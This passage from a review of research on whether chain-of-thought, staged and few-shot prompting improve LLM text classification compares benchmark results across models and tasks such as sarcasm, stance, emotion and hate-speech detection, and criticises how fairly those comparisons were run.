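| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.5 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 64.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.6 | 70.8 | 80.1 | 56.4 | 57.2 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 79.0 | 77.1 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 62.5 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3 | 74.8 | 77.7 | 67.0 | 64.9 | 66.3 |
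| GPT-5.2 | 85.9 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 79.4 |

Both kinds of reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's scores on both sets and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The small average gain from a plain chain on sarcasm came entirely from DeepSeek. With a plain chain, the other four models lost an average of 0.1 points on sarcasm and 1.8 on irony. The long-chain gains came mostly from DeepSeek and Kimi-K2, which had the lowest direct scores. The other three models gained an average of 1.0 points on sarcasm and lost 1.1 on irony. Switching models made more difference than adding reasoning. On both sets, GPT-5.2 scored higher with direct answers than any other model did with any strategy.

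Gemini's baseline may partly explain its losses. Guo and colleagues' efficiency figures imply that on the sarcasm tweets, Gemini used about 560 tokens per tweet for a "direct" answer, compared with about 13 for Kimi-K2. Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason without showing its reasoning. If it did so here, the comparison was between some reasoning and more reasoning. The token counts don't prove this, though, since GPT-4o-mini, which has no built-in reasoning, also used around 270 per tweet.

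### Repairing a lopsided direct answer

Some small models appear to gain a lot. With a plain chain of thought, Qwen3-8B's macro-F1 on sarcasm rose from 32.0 to 53.0 and Gemma-3-4B's rose from 28.6 to 47.3, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 62.1 to 52.2. Guo and colleagues often give gains as percentages of the starting score. Their largest figure, 112%, is Qwen3-8B's rise from 32.0 to 67.7 with tree of thoughts.

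A model's accuracy and macro-F1 on this test are enough to estimate how many tweets of each kind it flagged, if it always gave one of the two labels. The counts below are estimates rounded to the nearest ten.

| Model and prompt | Sarcastic tweets caught, of 200 | Other tweets wrongly flagged, of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 200 | 950 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain chain | 170 | 550 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct | 100 | 210 |
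| Llama-3.1-8B, plain chain | 190 | 610 |
| Kimi-K2, direct | 190 | 540 |
| Kimi-K2, long chain | 180 | 300 |

When answering directly, Qwen3-8B labeled almost every tweet sarcastic. With reasoning, it removed about 400 false positives but also lost about 30 correct flags. Removing the same number of flags at random would have lost around 75 correct ones, so the reasoning did help somewhat to distinguish sarcastic tweets from the rest. But direct answering had left a great many errors to correct, and the score with reasoning is still only about 7 points above the 46.2 that a classifier gets by flagging nothing.

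Without written reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B missed half of the sarcastic tweets but raised relatively few false alarms. With reasoning, it detected nearly all of the sarcastic tweets, but its score fell because its false alarms nearly tripled.

With reasoning, the two models scored similarly to each other and to the other two small models. On sarcasm, the four models' macro-F1 scores ranged from 28.6 to 62.1 when they answered directly and from 47.3 to 53.0 with a plain chain of thought. On irony, the range narrowed from 40.4–70.2 to 60.1–66.1. One explanation is that each model's direct answers reflect its own task prior, and that writing about a tweet replaces this prior with a shared tendency to find sarcasm in anything the models examine closely. Whether reasoning helps a model then depends largely on how bad its prior was.

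Kimi-K2's long chains of thought removed over 200 of the false alarms it raised when answering directly, but also lost about ten correct flags. That is a real improvement, but a stricter instruction or a higher flagging threshold might have achieved part of it without any reasoning. Comparing macro-F1 at a single operating point can't separate better judgement from greater caution, a distinction that matters a good deal for safety classifiers that have to keep false alarms very rare.

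Small models' results were mixed on the objective tasks too. With a plain chain of thought, all four improved by 0.7 to 5.6 points at classifying news topics but got worse by 1.3 to 11.4 points at classifying question types.

### Examples and token costs

Guo and colleagues repeated part of the test with four labelled examples in the prompt, using GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B. The examples changed how much reasoning helped. In the zero-shot test, a plain chain of thought had improved GPT-5.2's results by only 0.1 points on irony and 0.3 on sarcasm. When the prompts with and without reasoning both included examples, the gains were 2.5 and 2.2 points. For Qwen3-8B, the effect of reasoning went from a 5.6-point gain to a loss of about 1 point on news topics, and from a 5.9-point loss to a 7.6-point gain on question types. A zero-shot comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much reasoning will help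 in a few-shot prompt, even for the same model and texts.

On news topics, the examples and the reasoning may have improved accuracy in the same way. Four examples alone raised Qwen3-8B's direct score from 78.3 to 86.0, more than reasoning had. A reader can't tell from a story about a Supreme Court case on wine sales whether a dataset files it under "Business" or "World", but a few labelled stories might show how such stories are usually labelled.

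The next table shows what each strategy costs with GPT-5.2, averaged over the five test sets and without examples.

| Strategy | Macro-F1 | Tokens relative to a direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 87.3 | 1 |
| Plain chain of thought | 87.1 | 2.1 |
| Self-consistency | 87.7 | 13 |
| Tree of thoughts | 88.0 | 17 |
| Graph of thoughts | 88.7 | 18 |
| Long chain of thought | 89.0 | 3.7 |

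Long chains did best here and used far less compute than the methods that sample or search. Adding four examples to the direct prompt raised its average to 88.1, higher than a plain chain without examples. A plain chain with the examples averaged 89.0, the same as a long chain without them.

### Coding texts for social science

Social scientists usually have a codebook, a set of instructions written for human coders, and want to know whether a model can apply it. *Using LLMs for Classification of Text Messages from Experiments* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2025) adapted four codebooks into prompts for classifying messages that people had sent each other in economic experiments. For two sets of messages, the coder decides whether someone has made a promise, and for the other two, how many steps ahead a player is thinking. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the others, a level-1 player responds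 to level-0 players, and so on. Human coders had supplied the reference labels.

The researchers tested four versions of each prompt: the original, one with an instruction to reason step by step before classifying, one with the codebook's examples, and one with both. The examples had labels but no reasoning, so the combined version isn't quite the few-shot chain-of-thought prompt that Wei and colleagues introduced. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in per cent.

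| Prompt | Promises, single messages | Promises, group chats | Strategic thinking, jury game | Strategic thinking, coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 96 | 69 | 80 | 66 |
| With reasoning | 97 | 73 | 80 | 67 |
| With examples | – | 83 | 84 | 71 |
| With both | – | 85 | 91 | 71 |

Reasoning alone added between 0 and 4 points, and examples added between 4 and 14. The one-point gain on single messages is negligible because there were only 38 of them. In the jury game, reasoning did nothing by itself but added 7 points once the prompt contained examples. In the coordination games, which use the same concept with more levels to tell apart, reasoning added nothing beyond what the examples gave. The jury game's gain is therefore hard to explain by the type of task, even though counting steps of strategic thinking follows a formal model and so is closer than most labelling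 to the symbolic tasks on which Sprague and colleagues found large gains.

Results for the older and weaker GPT-3.5 were erratic. Reasoning alone changed its accuracy by anywhere from −6 to +8 points. In the group chats, examples alone raised accuracy by 3 points, but examples with reasoning lowered it by 3.

Hamerlik, Šuppa and colleagues, in *ChatGPT as Your n-th Annotator*, tested the same two generations of model on Slovak news about migration. The models had to judge, among other things, an article's stance towards migrants, the people who help them and migration policy. The results are less favourable to chain of thought than the abstract, which lists it among the techniques that improved performance. With English prompts, asking GPT-3.5 for an explanation lowered its average F1 from 70.2 to 69.4. GPT-4 did best, at 77.0, with Slovak prompts that asked for explanations, compared with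 75.2 for English prompts that didn't. Since the language also changed, the explanations may not have caused the improvement.

Hamerlik and colleagues compared a chain-of-thought prompt containing two labelled articles with a prompt that instead supplied the three labelled articles most similar to the new one. For stance towards migrants, GPT-3.5 scored 63.1 with either prompt. On whether an article concerned Slovakia, it scored 54.7 with the chain-of-thought prompt and 74.8 with similar articles, while always choosing the more common answer would have scored 62.4. GPT-4's chain-of-thought results were worse than they had expected. Because the prompts differed in both examples and reasoning, the study can't isolate the effect of either, but the results show no sign of a dependable benefit from written reasoning.

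### Reasoning models and written guidelines

Reasoning may be more useful when there are detailed rules to apply. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) gave models the full guidelines that human annotators had used for three collections of biomedical abstracts. The models had to mark each mention of a disease, chemical or other entity and assign it a type. An answer counted as correct only if the type and the exact start and end of the mention were all right.

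The comparison of more and less reasoning covered three model families. DeepSeek's reasoning model was compared with an ordinary DeepSeek model, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each tested with reasoning effort set high and low.

| Collection | GPT-5, low → high | Gemini 2.5 Pro, low → high | DeepSeek, ordinary → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.48 → 0.63 | 0.29 → 0.55 |
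| BC5CDR | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.70 → 0.76 | 0.57 → 0.64 |
| BioRED | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.43 → 0.53 |

With the guidelines, F1 rose in all nine comparisons, by an average of 0.09. Without them, Kim and colleagues found a similar but weaker trend. This pattern would be expected if reasoning helps a model check a text against a rule and its exceptions. Adding the guidelines often improved F1 more than the extra reasoning did. On the NCBI collection, adding them raised GPT-5's F1 from 0.46 to 0.73 at high effort, while raising the effort from low to high with the guidelines in place increased it by only 0.04.

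The result suggests that zero-shot benchmarks with one-line instructions may understate how much reasoning helps a classifier that has a real policy to follow. A long moderation policy with definitions, exemptions and protected groups is more like these guidelines than like the question "Is this sarcastic?" But the study doesn't establish this, because it didn't involve labelling hate speech or anything like it. Marking diseases in abstracts is a different task from judging posts, and much of the difficulty is in deciding where a mention begins and ends.

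### What is known about current models

The September 2026 study *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* tested much newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In total, 19 language models labeled 18 sets of texts without being shown examples. The OpenAI and Google models ran at low reasoning effort, and Kimi K2.6 ran with its reasoning switched off. The scores therefore show how recent models perform with limited reasoning, but not the effect of additional reasoning.

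On a six-way classification of implicit hate speech, which expresses hatred without open slurs or threats, the best new model reached a macro-F1 of 59.7. A much smaller model that earlier researchers had trained on labelled examples scored 62.5. On stance, the best new model scored 75.8, slightly below the 76.0 that GPT-4 reached in 2023. Across the 17 tasks with a comparable figure, the best new model trailed the small trained model on nine.

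Empathy in peer-support conversations is the most striking case. All 19 models scored between 20.6 and 31.4, below the 33.3 listed for random guessing, while the small trained model scored 71.6. Models this capable can presumably recognise a kind reply, but they lack the dataset's convention for grading one, which a classifier can learn from labelled examples. A longer chain of thought about the same message seems unlikely to reveal that convention unless the prompt describes it.

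It is also less clear what a chain-of-thought prompt adds to reasoning models, since they reason anyway. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each question 25 times per prompt. Adding "Think step by step" changed the average scores of three reasoning models by +2.9%, +3.1% and −3.3%, and their answers took 20% to 80% longer. Models without built-in reasoning gained more, up to 13.5%, but some became less consistent and missed questions that they had always answered correctly without the prompt.

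These were science questions with settled answers, so the size of the effects may not carry over to labelling, but the choice of baseline still matters there. Meincke and colleagues found that many models write some reasoning unless the prompt forbids it. A researcher who forbids reasoning in one condition and asks for it in the other will therefore tend to find a larger benefit than one who compares asking for it with the model's default behaviour.

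### What benchmark scores leave open

Reasoning often affects labels less than wording does. *Evaluating Decision Models* tested 16 models on three of its tasks, with and without an extra line asking them to state their confidence. Accuracy typically changed by 1.7 points. On implicit hate speech, the typical change was 3.9 points, and GLM 5.3 gained 11.4. The line had nothing to do with how to classify the text, yet it changed the results more than a plain chain of thought did in most of Guo and colleagues' comparisons of large models. A study that compares one direct prompt with one reasoning prompt therefore can't show whether a difference of a few points comes from the reasoning.

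How the model is asked to reason also matters. *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Belay, Ameer et al., 2026) compared three reasoning prompts for labelling emotions in 11 languages. The first was a standard chain-of-thought prompt. The second asked the model to estimate the writer's arousal and then interpret it in context, following a theory that emotion is bodily arousal plus an interpretation of it. The third asked how the event affected the writer's goals, who caused it and whether the writer could cope.

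| Model | Standard | Arousal, then interpretation | Appraisal of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.5 | 57.7 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.2 | 55.5 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.5 | 58.1 | 62.2 |

The choice of prompt hardly mattered for Llama, but it made a difference of 28 points for Gemma. The standard prompt worked about as well as the others when Gemma rated the intensity of emotions, so the very low score probably reflects a bad match between one prompt and one task. A researcher who used only that prompt might have concluded that reasoning ruins Gemma's judgement of emotion. In an example from Belay and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was given the standard prompt but declined to show its step-by-step reasoning and gave a short justification instead. With such models, the visible text in the "chain of thought" condition may not be the reasoning that came before the label.

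The test texts and labels may have been in the models' training data, because all 18 tasks in *Evaluating Decision Models* and Guo and colleagues' five sets are public and older than the models. Leakage would generally raise scores. It could also distort the comparison between answers with and without written reasoning, because a model that has memorised the correct label can give it directly, so reasoning can't improve the answer and might lead the model to a wrong one. How often this happens is unknown.

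Finally, Nakamura and colleagues point out that a label that differs from the reference may still be defensible. In one case that Guo and colleagues present as an example of reasoning spoiling a correct answer, the model had to identify what kind of answer the question "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" calls for. It gave the reference label, "Human", when answering directly, but chose "Description" after a chain of thought. The second answer lowered the score, though it is arguably better, because anyone who asks this question already has the name and wants to know about the man. Reasoning can also raise a score by bringing a model closer to a debatable convention.

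Human coders often disagreed about the labels for the Slovak articles, too. One of the researchers read the models' explanations, and most seemed logical. Hamerlik and colleagues took this as a hint that the guidelines or the annotation process might be at fault. They may be right, but the explanations could also seem logical if the models had made mistakes and justified them well.

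## Direct tests of two-stage prompts

He and colleagues tested explain-then-annotate on three tasks. In this method, a model explains labelled examples, and those explanations go into the labelling prompt. The labelling model was text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI has since retired, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The tasks were to judge whether an advertising keyword was relevant to a search, to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (for example, "place" in an invitation to someone's home and "place" in a political system), and to answer yes/no questions about a passage. ChatGPT wrote five explanations for each example, which gave five versions of the prompt, and the table shows their average accuracy in per cent.

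| Labeller | Keyword relevance | Word sense | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 80 | 89 |
| Model, zero-shot | 70.0 | 59.8 | 84.3 |
| Model, plain few-shot | 67.8 | 66.4 | 89.1 |
| Model, explain-then-annotate | 75.6 | 69.2 | 89.2 |

On the relevance task, the model with explanations beat the crowd workers and the other two prompts. But its prompt had four explained examples, while the plain few-shot prompt had eight examples. Eight plain examples did worse than none, so four might have done better than eight. The 5.6-point gain over the zero-shot prompt is a safer estimate of what the explained examples added. On the other two tasks, both few-shot prompts had eight examples, and the explanations added 2.8 and 0.1 points.

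The explanations may have helped on the yes/no questions by more than 0.1 points. When He and colleagues made small changes to the template, the plain few-shot prompt fell from about 89% to below 80%. The prompts with explanations lost less and scored about 4 points higher. Explanations therefore give some protection against a bad template but add almost nothing to a good one.

### What the explanations contributed

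He and colleagues then changed the explanations for the relevance task to see which parts mattered.

| Explanations in the examples | Accuracy, 350 development items | Accuracy, 1,000 test items |
|---|---|---|
| Written with the label known | 74.2 | 75.6 |
| The same, minus the opening sentence that states the label | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| The same, minus the closing sentence that states the label | 74.1 | 75.4 |
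| Written without the label | 72.6 | 72.8 |

Withholding the label, which allows explanations that defend wrong answers, lowered performance by nearly 3 points on the test set and 1.5 on the development set. Even with these flawed explanations, the model scored 5 points higher than with the plain few-shot prompt.

Deleting the opening sentence is the more informative change, because a model that copies the shortened explanations gives its reasons before its label instead of after it. If the labels were better because the model reasoned about each new keyword, this change should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell by 0.8 points. So most of the advantage over plain examples probably didn't come from reasons the model wrote itself.

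The explanations may instead have worked as extra guidance on the criteria. The relevance task has an unusual definition, under which competing products, accessories and things people often buy together all count as relevant. A bare label of "Bad" doesn't show which part of that definition the pair failed, but one of ChatGPT's explanations gives a specific reason, that the keyword couldn't stand in for the product in the search. He and colleagues describe the explanations as making the annotation guidelines more informative. The yes/no questions have no comparable definition to clarify, and the explanations added almost nothing there with the original template.

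A simple experiment would help settle this. The researcher would keep the explanations in the examples but have the model output only a label for each new text. If accuracy stayed near 75%, the model's own reasoning would be unnecessary, and omitting it would save most of the output tokens.

Explanations written by a model that already knows the label can also serve as training data. In *Two-Stage Reasoning-Infused Learning*, Henrichsen and Krebs (2025) had a small model write reasons for 16,000 texts already labelled with one of six emotions. They trained a second model, with 1 billion parameters, to write such reasons before the label, and a copy of it to write only the label. The model trained to write reasons reached 58.4% accuracy, compared with 49.7% for the label-only copy.

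The gain in macro-F1 was smaller, from 0.40 to 0.43, because the model with reasons almost stopped recognising surprise. It found 1 of the 66 surprised texts in the test set, compared with 9 for the model without reasons. Henrichsen and Krebs suspect that the generated reasons were poor for such a rare emotion. GPT-4.1, which they tested without training, scored 32.0%, less than the 34.8% it would have got by answering "joy" every time. A model that capable should beat 34.8% easily, so the prompt or the labels may have been at fault.

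The model that gave reasons sometimes chose a label that contradicted them. For example, it correctly labelled a text about feeling like a wound-up doll as "fear" after reasoning that the writer's alienation "points toward joy".

### Clues before reasoning

CARP, the clues-then-reasoning prompt of Sun and colleagues, uses a single call, so it tests whether a fixed sequence of steps helps, not whether separate calls do. The comparison is otherwise well controlled, since direct answers, a plain chain of thought and CARP all used text-davinci-003 and drew their examples by the same methods. The table gives average accuracy over two sets of film reviews and three sets of news stories, calculated from the published score for each set.

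| Examples in the prompt | Direct answer | Plain chain of thought | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 90.9 | 91.8 |
| 16 random texts | 91.3 | 92.8 | 95.0 |
| 16 texts with similar meaning | 92.8 | 93.4 | 95.2 |
| 16 texts chosen by a classifier trained on the task | 94.1 | 94.4 | 96.0 |

CARP beat the plain chain by 0.9 to 2.2 points. Its lead over direct answers shrank from 3.8 points with random examples to 1.9 with the best-chosen ones, so the benefits of good examples and written analysis partly overlap. In a separate test that limited the labelled texts the prompt could draw on, CARP led direct answers by an average of 0.9 points with 16 texts per category and 1.6 points with 1,024. A researcher who has just invented a category is more likely to have close to 16 labelled texts than 1,024.

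Sun and colleagues also removed parts of the examples. The clues are lists of telling words, such as "agreed", "sell" and "board approval" for a story about a company takeover. Without them, accuracy fell by 1.3 points on one set of film reviews and 3.0 on one set of news stories. Without the reasoning, it fell by 1.1 and 0.5 points. On the news stories, CARP without clues scored 95.3%, slightly below the 95.6% of a direct answer with the same choice of examples, so the clues helped there but the reasoning by itself did not.

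### Three hops to an implicit opinion

"Try the tandoori salmon!" recommends a dish without any word of praise, and *Reasoning Implicit Sentiment with Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that almost all existing classifiers labeled it neutral. The paper's three-hop method, THOR, prompts the model for the aspect, then the opinion, then the sentiment. Fei, Li and colleagues tested it on restaurant and laptop reviews. These are the F1 scores on the implicit cases for Flan-T5, an open 11-billion-parameter model from Google, without training on the task.

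| Prompt | Restaurants | Laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 45.3 | 33.7 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 47.4 | 35.7 |
| Three-hop reasoning | 52.8 | 40.8 |

Three-hop reasoning gained about 7 points over the direct question and 5 over a generic chain of thought. This is good evidence that questions suited to the task can work better than a general instruction to reason, at least for this model. A 250-million-parameter version of Flan-T5 gained 1 point or less.

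Some of the gain comes from voting, in which the method samples several answers at each hop and keeps those that agree best. Fei and colleagues removed the voting only in tests where they had trained the model on the task. In those tests, voting accounted for about half of the method's advantage over a direct question on the implicit cases. The second question also presupposes that the writer has an opinion about the salmon, a hint that the direct question doesn't contain.

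The paper's abstract reports a much larger gain, over 50% in F1. That is the gain of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) using three-hop reasoning over a BERT model (110 million parameters) that scored 30.0 on the restaurant reviews. Flan-T5 scored 57.1 on the same reviews with a direct question, so much of the gain comes from using a larger model.

Later researchers have mostly built on the method or used it as a baseline. *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* compares it with plain few-shot prompts, examples that include reasoning, and self-consistency on the same two sets of reviews. That 2025 paper still used LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are all far behind current models.

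### Six steps to a stance

*Chain of Stance* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses six steps to classify the stance of a tweet. The model describes the tweet's context, main point and tone, compares the tweet with each possible stance, checks its reasoning for consistency and then decides. The tweets concern five targets, such as abortion and Hillary Clinton, and the score is the average F1 for "favor" and "against".

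| Model | Without the chain | With the chain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 70.7 | 76.4 | 5.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 63.5 | 71.6 | 8.1 |
| LLaMA 2-7B | 58.0 | 73.7 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA 3-8B | 70.0 | 76.2 | 6.3 |

The weakest baseline gained most, as when lopsided direct answers were corrected in single-call tests. Some of the improvement depends on very few tweets. Three of the four models gained most on climate change, where one of the two stances that make up the score has only 26 tweets in the training and test sets combined. Without this target, the average gains fall to between 4.0 and 12.8 points, which is still substantial.

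Those gains are hard to interpret for two reasons. Ma and colleagues did not compare their six steps with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so the six steps may have done no better than any other reasoning. They also present the method as prompting, but their set-up lists settings for training each model for up to 10 epochs (passes through the training data), so it is unclear how much of the score came from the prompt alone.

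### Hate speech and the coders' own steps

The largest well-documented gain in content moderation comes from HateGuard, which *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes. The researchers collected tweets about Covid-19, the attack on the US Capitol and the Russian invasion of Ukraine, and crowd workers labelled a random sample of 4,000. HateGuard has GPT-4 answer a series of questions about each tweet:

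1. Does it mention a group or a person?
2. Does it contain derogatory language?
3. Is that language aimed at the group or person?
4. Does it incite hate against them?
5. Given these answers, is the tweet hateful?

The third question is meant to deal with tweets that name a nationality and contain an insult aimed at something else. One such tweet praises scenes of Chinese New Year and curses the writer's "stupid camera".

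The researchers compared HateGuard with a general hate-speech prompt from earlier work, also run on GPT-4. The figures below are simple averages over six topics.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| HateGuard | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Most of the improvement is in precision. A model has several chances to clear a tweet if it must find a target, an insult, a connection between them and incitement before flagging it. Greater caution alone would have lowered recall, but recall rose on five of the six topics, so HateGuard separated hateful tweets from the rest better than the general prompt did.

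The two prompts didn't contain the same information. HateGuard extracts new targets and insults from 10 to 20 recent tweets and adds them to its questions. One such term was "maskhole", for someone who refuses to wear a mask. If a model's training data didn't include the word, the model has to infer its meaning from the tweet unless the prompt supplies it.

The questions also follow the codebook used to create the reference labels. Annotators first looked for a person or group, then for derogatory language, then for a link between the two, and the people who wrote the codebook corrected the results. HateGuard therefore gave GPT-4 much of the procedure that had produced the labels. This is a sensible way to enforce a policy, since a moderator wants the model to apply the platform's definition rather than its own. But a single prompt containing the codebook and the new terms might have closed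 most of the gap, and the comparison can't show how much the separate questions added.

### Checking the first answer

Other designs add a stage in which the model reviews its reasoning. *Implicit Sentiment Analysis Based on Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) has the model analyse the implied aspects and opinions, review that analysis critically and then label the text. Guo and colleagues describe a method by Lai and colleagues that also reasons first and verifies afterwards, but they did not include it in their benchmark. Chain of Stance has a similar step, a consistency check, but Ma and colleagues only tested removing the whole chain, so the value of the check is unknown.

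Guo and colleagues retested bagging of cues, a specialised method for detecting sarcasm, on newer models. The method comes from the same framework as the chain of contradiction. It changed macro-F1 very little for large models, but its effects on small ones were large and inconsistent.

| Model | Irony, direct | Irony, bagging of cues | Sarcasm, direct | Sarcasm, bagging of cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
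| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 67.9 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 40.4 | 38.9 | 28.6 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2 | 48.2 | 62.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.0 | 62.3 | 32.0 | 50.3 |

The same method raised Qwen's sarcasm score by 18 points and lowered Llama's by 29. A researcher who tested only one of these models would confidently draw the wrong conclusion about the method. The retest doesn't cover the chain of contradiction itself, but it suggests that a gain on one model may not carry over to another.

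### One call or two: evidence from mathematics

The clearest test of splitting a prompt involves checking mathematics, not labelling posts. In *LLMs can Find Mathematical Reasoning Mistakes by Pedagogical Chain-of-Thought*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to look for the first wrong step in written solutions. The first call contains the problem and the steps so far, but not the step under review, and the model predicts the concepts, approach and calculations that come next. The second call adds the actual step, and the model compares it with its prediction.

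Jiang and colleagues made the one-call version by merging the two prompts, so the model had the step in its input while generating its expectations. They ran both versions on 300 solutions to arithmetic problems and 300 to competition problems.

| Measure (%) | Arithmetic, two calls | Arithmetic, one call | Competition, two calls | Competition, one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake located correctly | 83.0 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 35.0 |
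| Solution correctly judged right or wrong | 89.3 | 81.0 | 79.3 | 61.0 |
| Wrong solutions detected | 96.2 | 85.3 | 81.9 | 60.5 |

With one call, the model missed many more of the wrong solutions. Jiang and colleagues believe that it relied on the step it could see instead of working out for itself what to expect, a problem they call "lazy LLMs". The two-call version prevented this by withholding the step from the first call. The benefit therefore seems to come from hiding the step, so splitting a prompt without hiding anything might not have the same effect.

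A classifier can't analyse a post without seeing it, so the design doesn't transfer directly. The closest parallel is a review stage, where a model that sees the first label while checking it may rely on that label, much as GPT-4 relied on the written step. To avoid this, the second call could leave out the first label and reasoning, and a program could compare the two labels afterwards. The improvement of 8 to 18 points in overall judgements may not carry over, because a sarcastic tweet has no correct next step for the model to work out.

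Extra calls did less well in Jiang and colleagues' other comparisons. GPT-4's overall accuracy on arithmetic was 76.0% with a basic two-call prompt that asked for an analysis and then a verdict, and 88.3% with SelfCheck, an earlier method that makes five calls to check a step. On the competition problems, SelfCheck was less accurate than the basic prompt, scoring 70.3% against 73.0% with GPT-4 and 68.7% against 78.3% with GPT-4 Turbo. Jiang and colleagues suggest that SelfCheck sometimes misstates the aim of a difficult step in an early call, then accepts the wrong step because its check and the step are based on the same mistake.

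### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether staging improves labels, a researcher has to hold four things constant:

- **Model.** Both prompts should run on the same version with the same settings.
- **Examples.** Both should contain the same labelled texts, or none.
- **Information.** A definition, a list of slurs or a hint about the category should appear in both prompts or in neither.
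- **Token budget.** The cheaper prompt should get a chance to use the same amount of computation, for instance by voting over several direct answers.

Each of the main studies includes at least one comparison on a single model. They differ on the other conditions.

| Study | Same examples? | Same information? | Similar token budget? | Isolates the number of calls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, relevance | No, four against eight | Yes, apart from model-written explanations | No | No |
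| He and colleagues, other tasks | Eight in each prompt | Yes, apart from model-written explanations | No | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Same selection methods | Yes, apart from model-written clues and reasons | No | No, one call throughout |
| Fei and colleagues | None used | Nearly; one question presupposes an opinion | No, voting at each hop | No |
| Ma and colleagues | None in the main comparison | Partly; the steps say what to look for | No | No |
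| HateGuard | None used | No, extra terms and the codebook's steps | No | No |
| Jiang and colleagues, mathematics | None used | Same instructions, but the first call hides a step | Roughly | Nearly |

None of the classification studies meets all four conditions, and none varies only the number of calls. Jiang and colleagues come closest, but their task isn't content classification. Among the rest, the best-controlled comparisons are those that gave CARP or explain-then-annotate the same number of examples as the direct prompt, and the gains over the direct prompt are mostly between 0 and 4 points. The larger gains come from studies in which the staged prompt also had extra information or extra votes, or was compared with a very weak baseline.

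HateGuard would be a good candidate for a proper test. Every version of the prompt would contain the codebook and the list of new insults, and GPT-4 or a newer model would label the same tweets in four ways:

| Version | What the model does |
|---|---|
| A | Outputs a bare label |
| B | Answers the five questions and gives the label in one call |
| C | Answers the same questions in separate calls |
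| D | Outputs several bare labels, from differently worded prompts, with a majority vote; total tokens match C |

The difference between A and B would measure the effect of writing out the answers, and the difference between B and C would measure the effect of separating the calls. D would show whether using as many tokens as C, but without any reasoning, would help as much. If A alone scored about 0.94, the codebook and the list of insults would explain HateGuard's advantage, and the platform could get the same advantage by asking for a direct answer.

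## Experiments that scramble, reorder or cut the reasoning

If written reasoning leads a model to its label, damaging the reasoning should change the label. Researchers test this by damaging the reasoning, keeping the text being classified the same, and counting how often the label changes. They can damage the reasoning in the prompt's examples or the reasoning the model writes about the text being classified.

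A model that sees damaged examples still writes fresh reasoning about the new text before labelling it. If its labels stay the same, it didn't need the examples' reasoning, but it may have relied on its own. To test the model's own reasoning *z*, a researcher lets the model finish, replaces *z* with a damaged version *z*′ and asks for the label at once. The label then comes from p(y|x, z′) instead of p(y|x, z). For the post thanking Mayor Dunn for a three-hour speech, the damage might look like this:

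| Damage | What the model sees | What an unchanged label suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels in the examples | The late-train post, labelled "not sarcastic" | The model didn't learn the category from the examples' labels |
| Random reasoning in the examples | The late-train post, with the reasoning about library hours | The model didn't need the examples' reasoning |
| Truncation | "Few people want a three-hour speech", then a request for the label | The rest of the reasoning wasn't needed |
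| Inserted mistake | "Most people enjoy a three-hour speech" | The label didn't depend on that step |
| Filler | A row of dots | The label didn't depend on the content of the reasoning |
| Shuffling | The model's own sentences in random order | The order of the steps didn't matter |

### Random labels in the examples

Early experiments changed the examples' labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, with 16 labelled examples per prompt on 26 datasets, including some for hate speech and sentiment. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, and by an average of 2.6 on classification tasks. Even with random labels, the models scored much higher than they did with no examples.

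With two categories, about half of all random labels are correct by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried examples whose labels were all wrong. MetaICL, a small model trained to learn from examples, kept 92% of the benefit of correct examples on classification tasks. GPT-J did nearly 10% worse than with correct labels. Other changes often lowered scores more than random labels did. Taking the example texts from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels in the usual way. The examples seemed mainly to indicate the task, which the models then did in the way they had already learned.

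Later work weakened this conclusion. *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which random labels significantly reduced performance once the prompt contained more of them. In the newer experiments described earlier, swapping labels also changed models' predictions. Models therefore learn from the labels in their examples, but their task prior limits how much.

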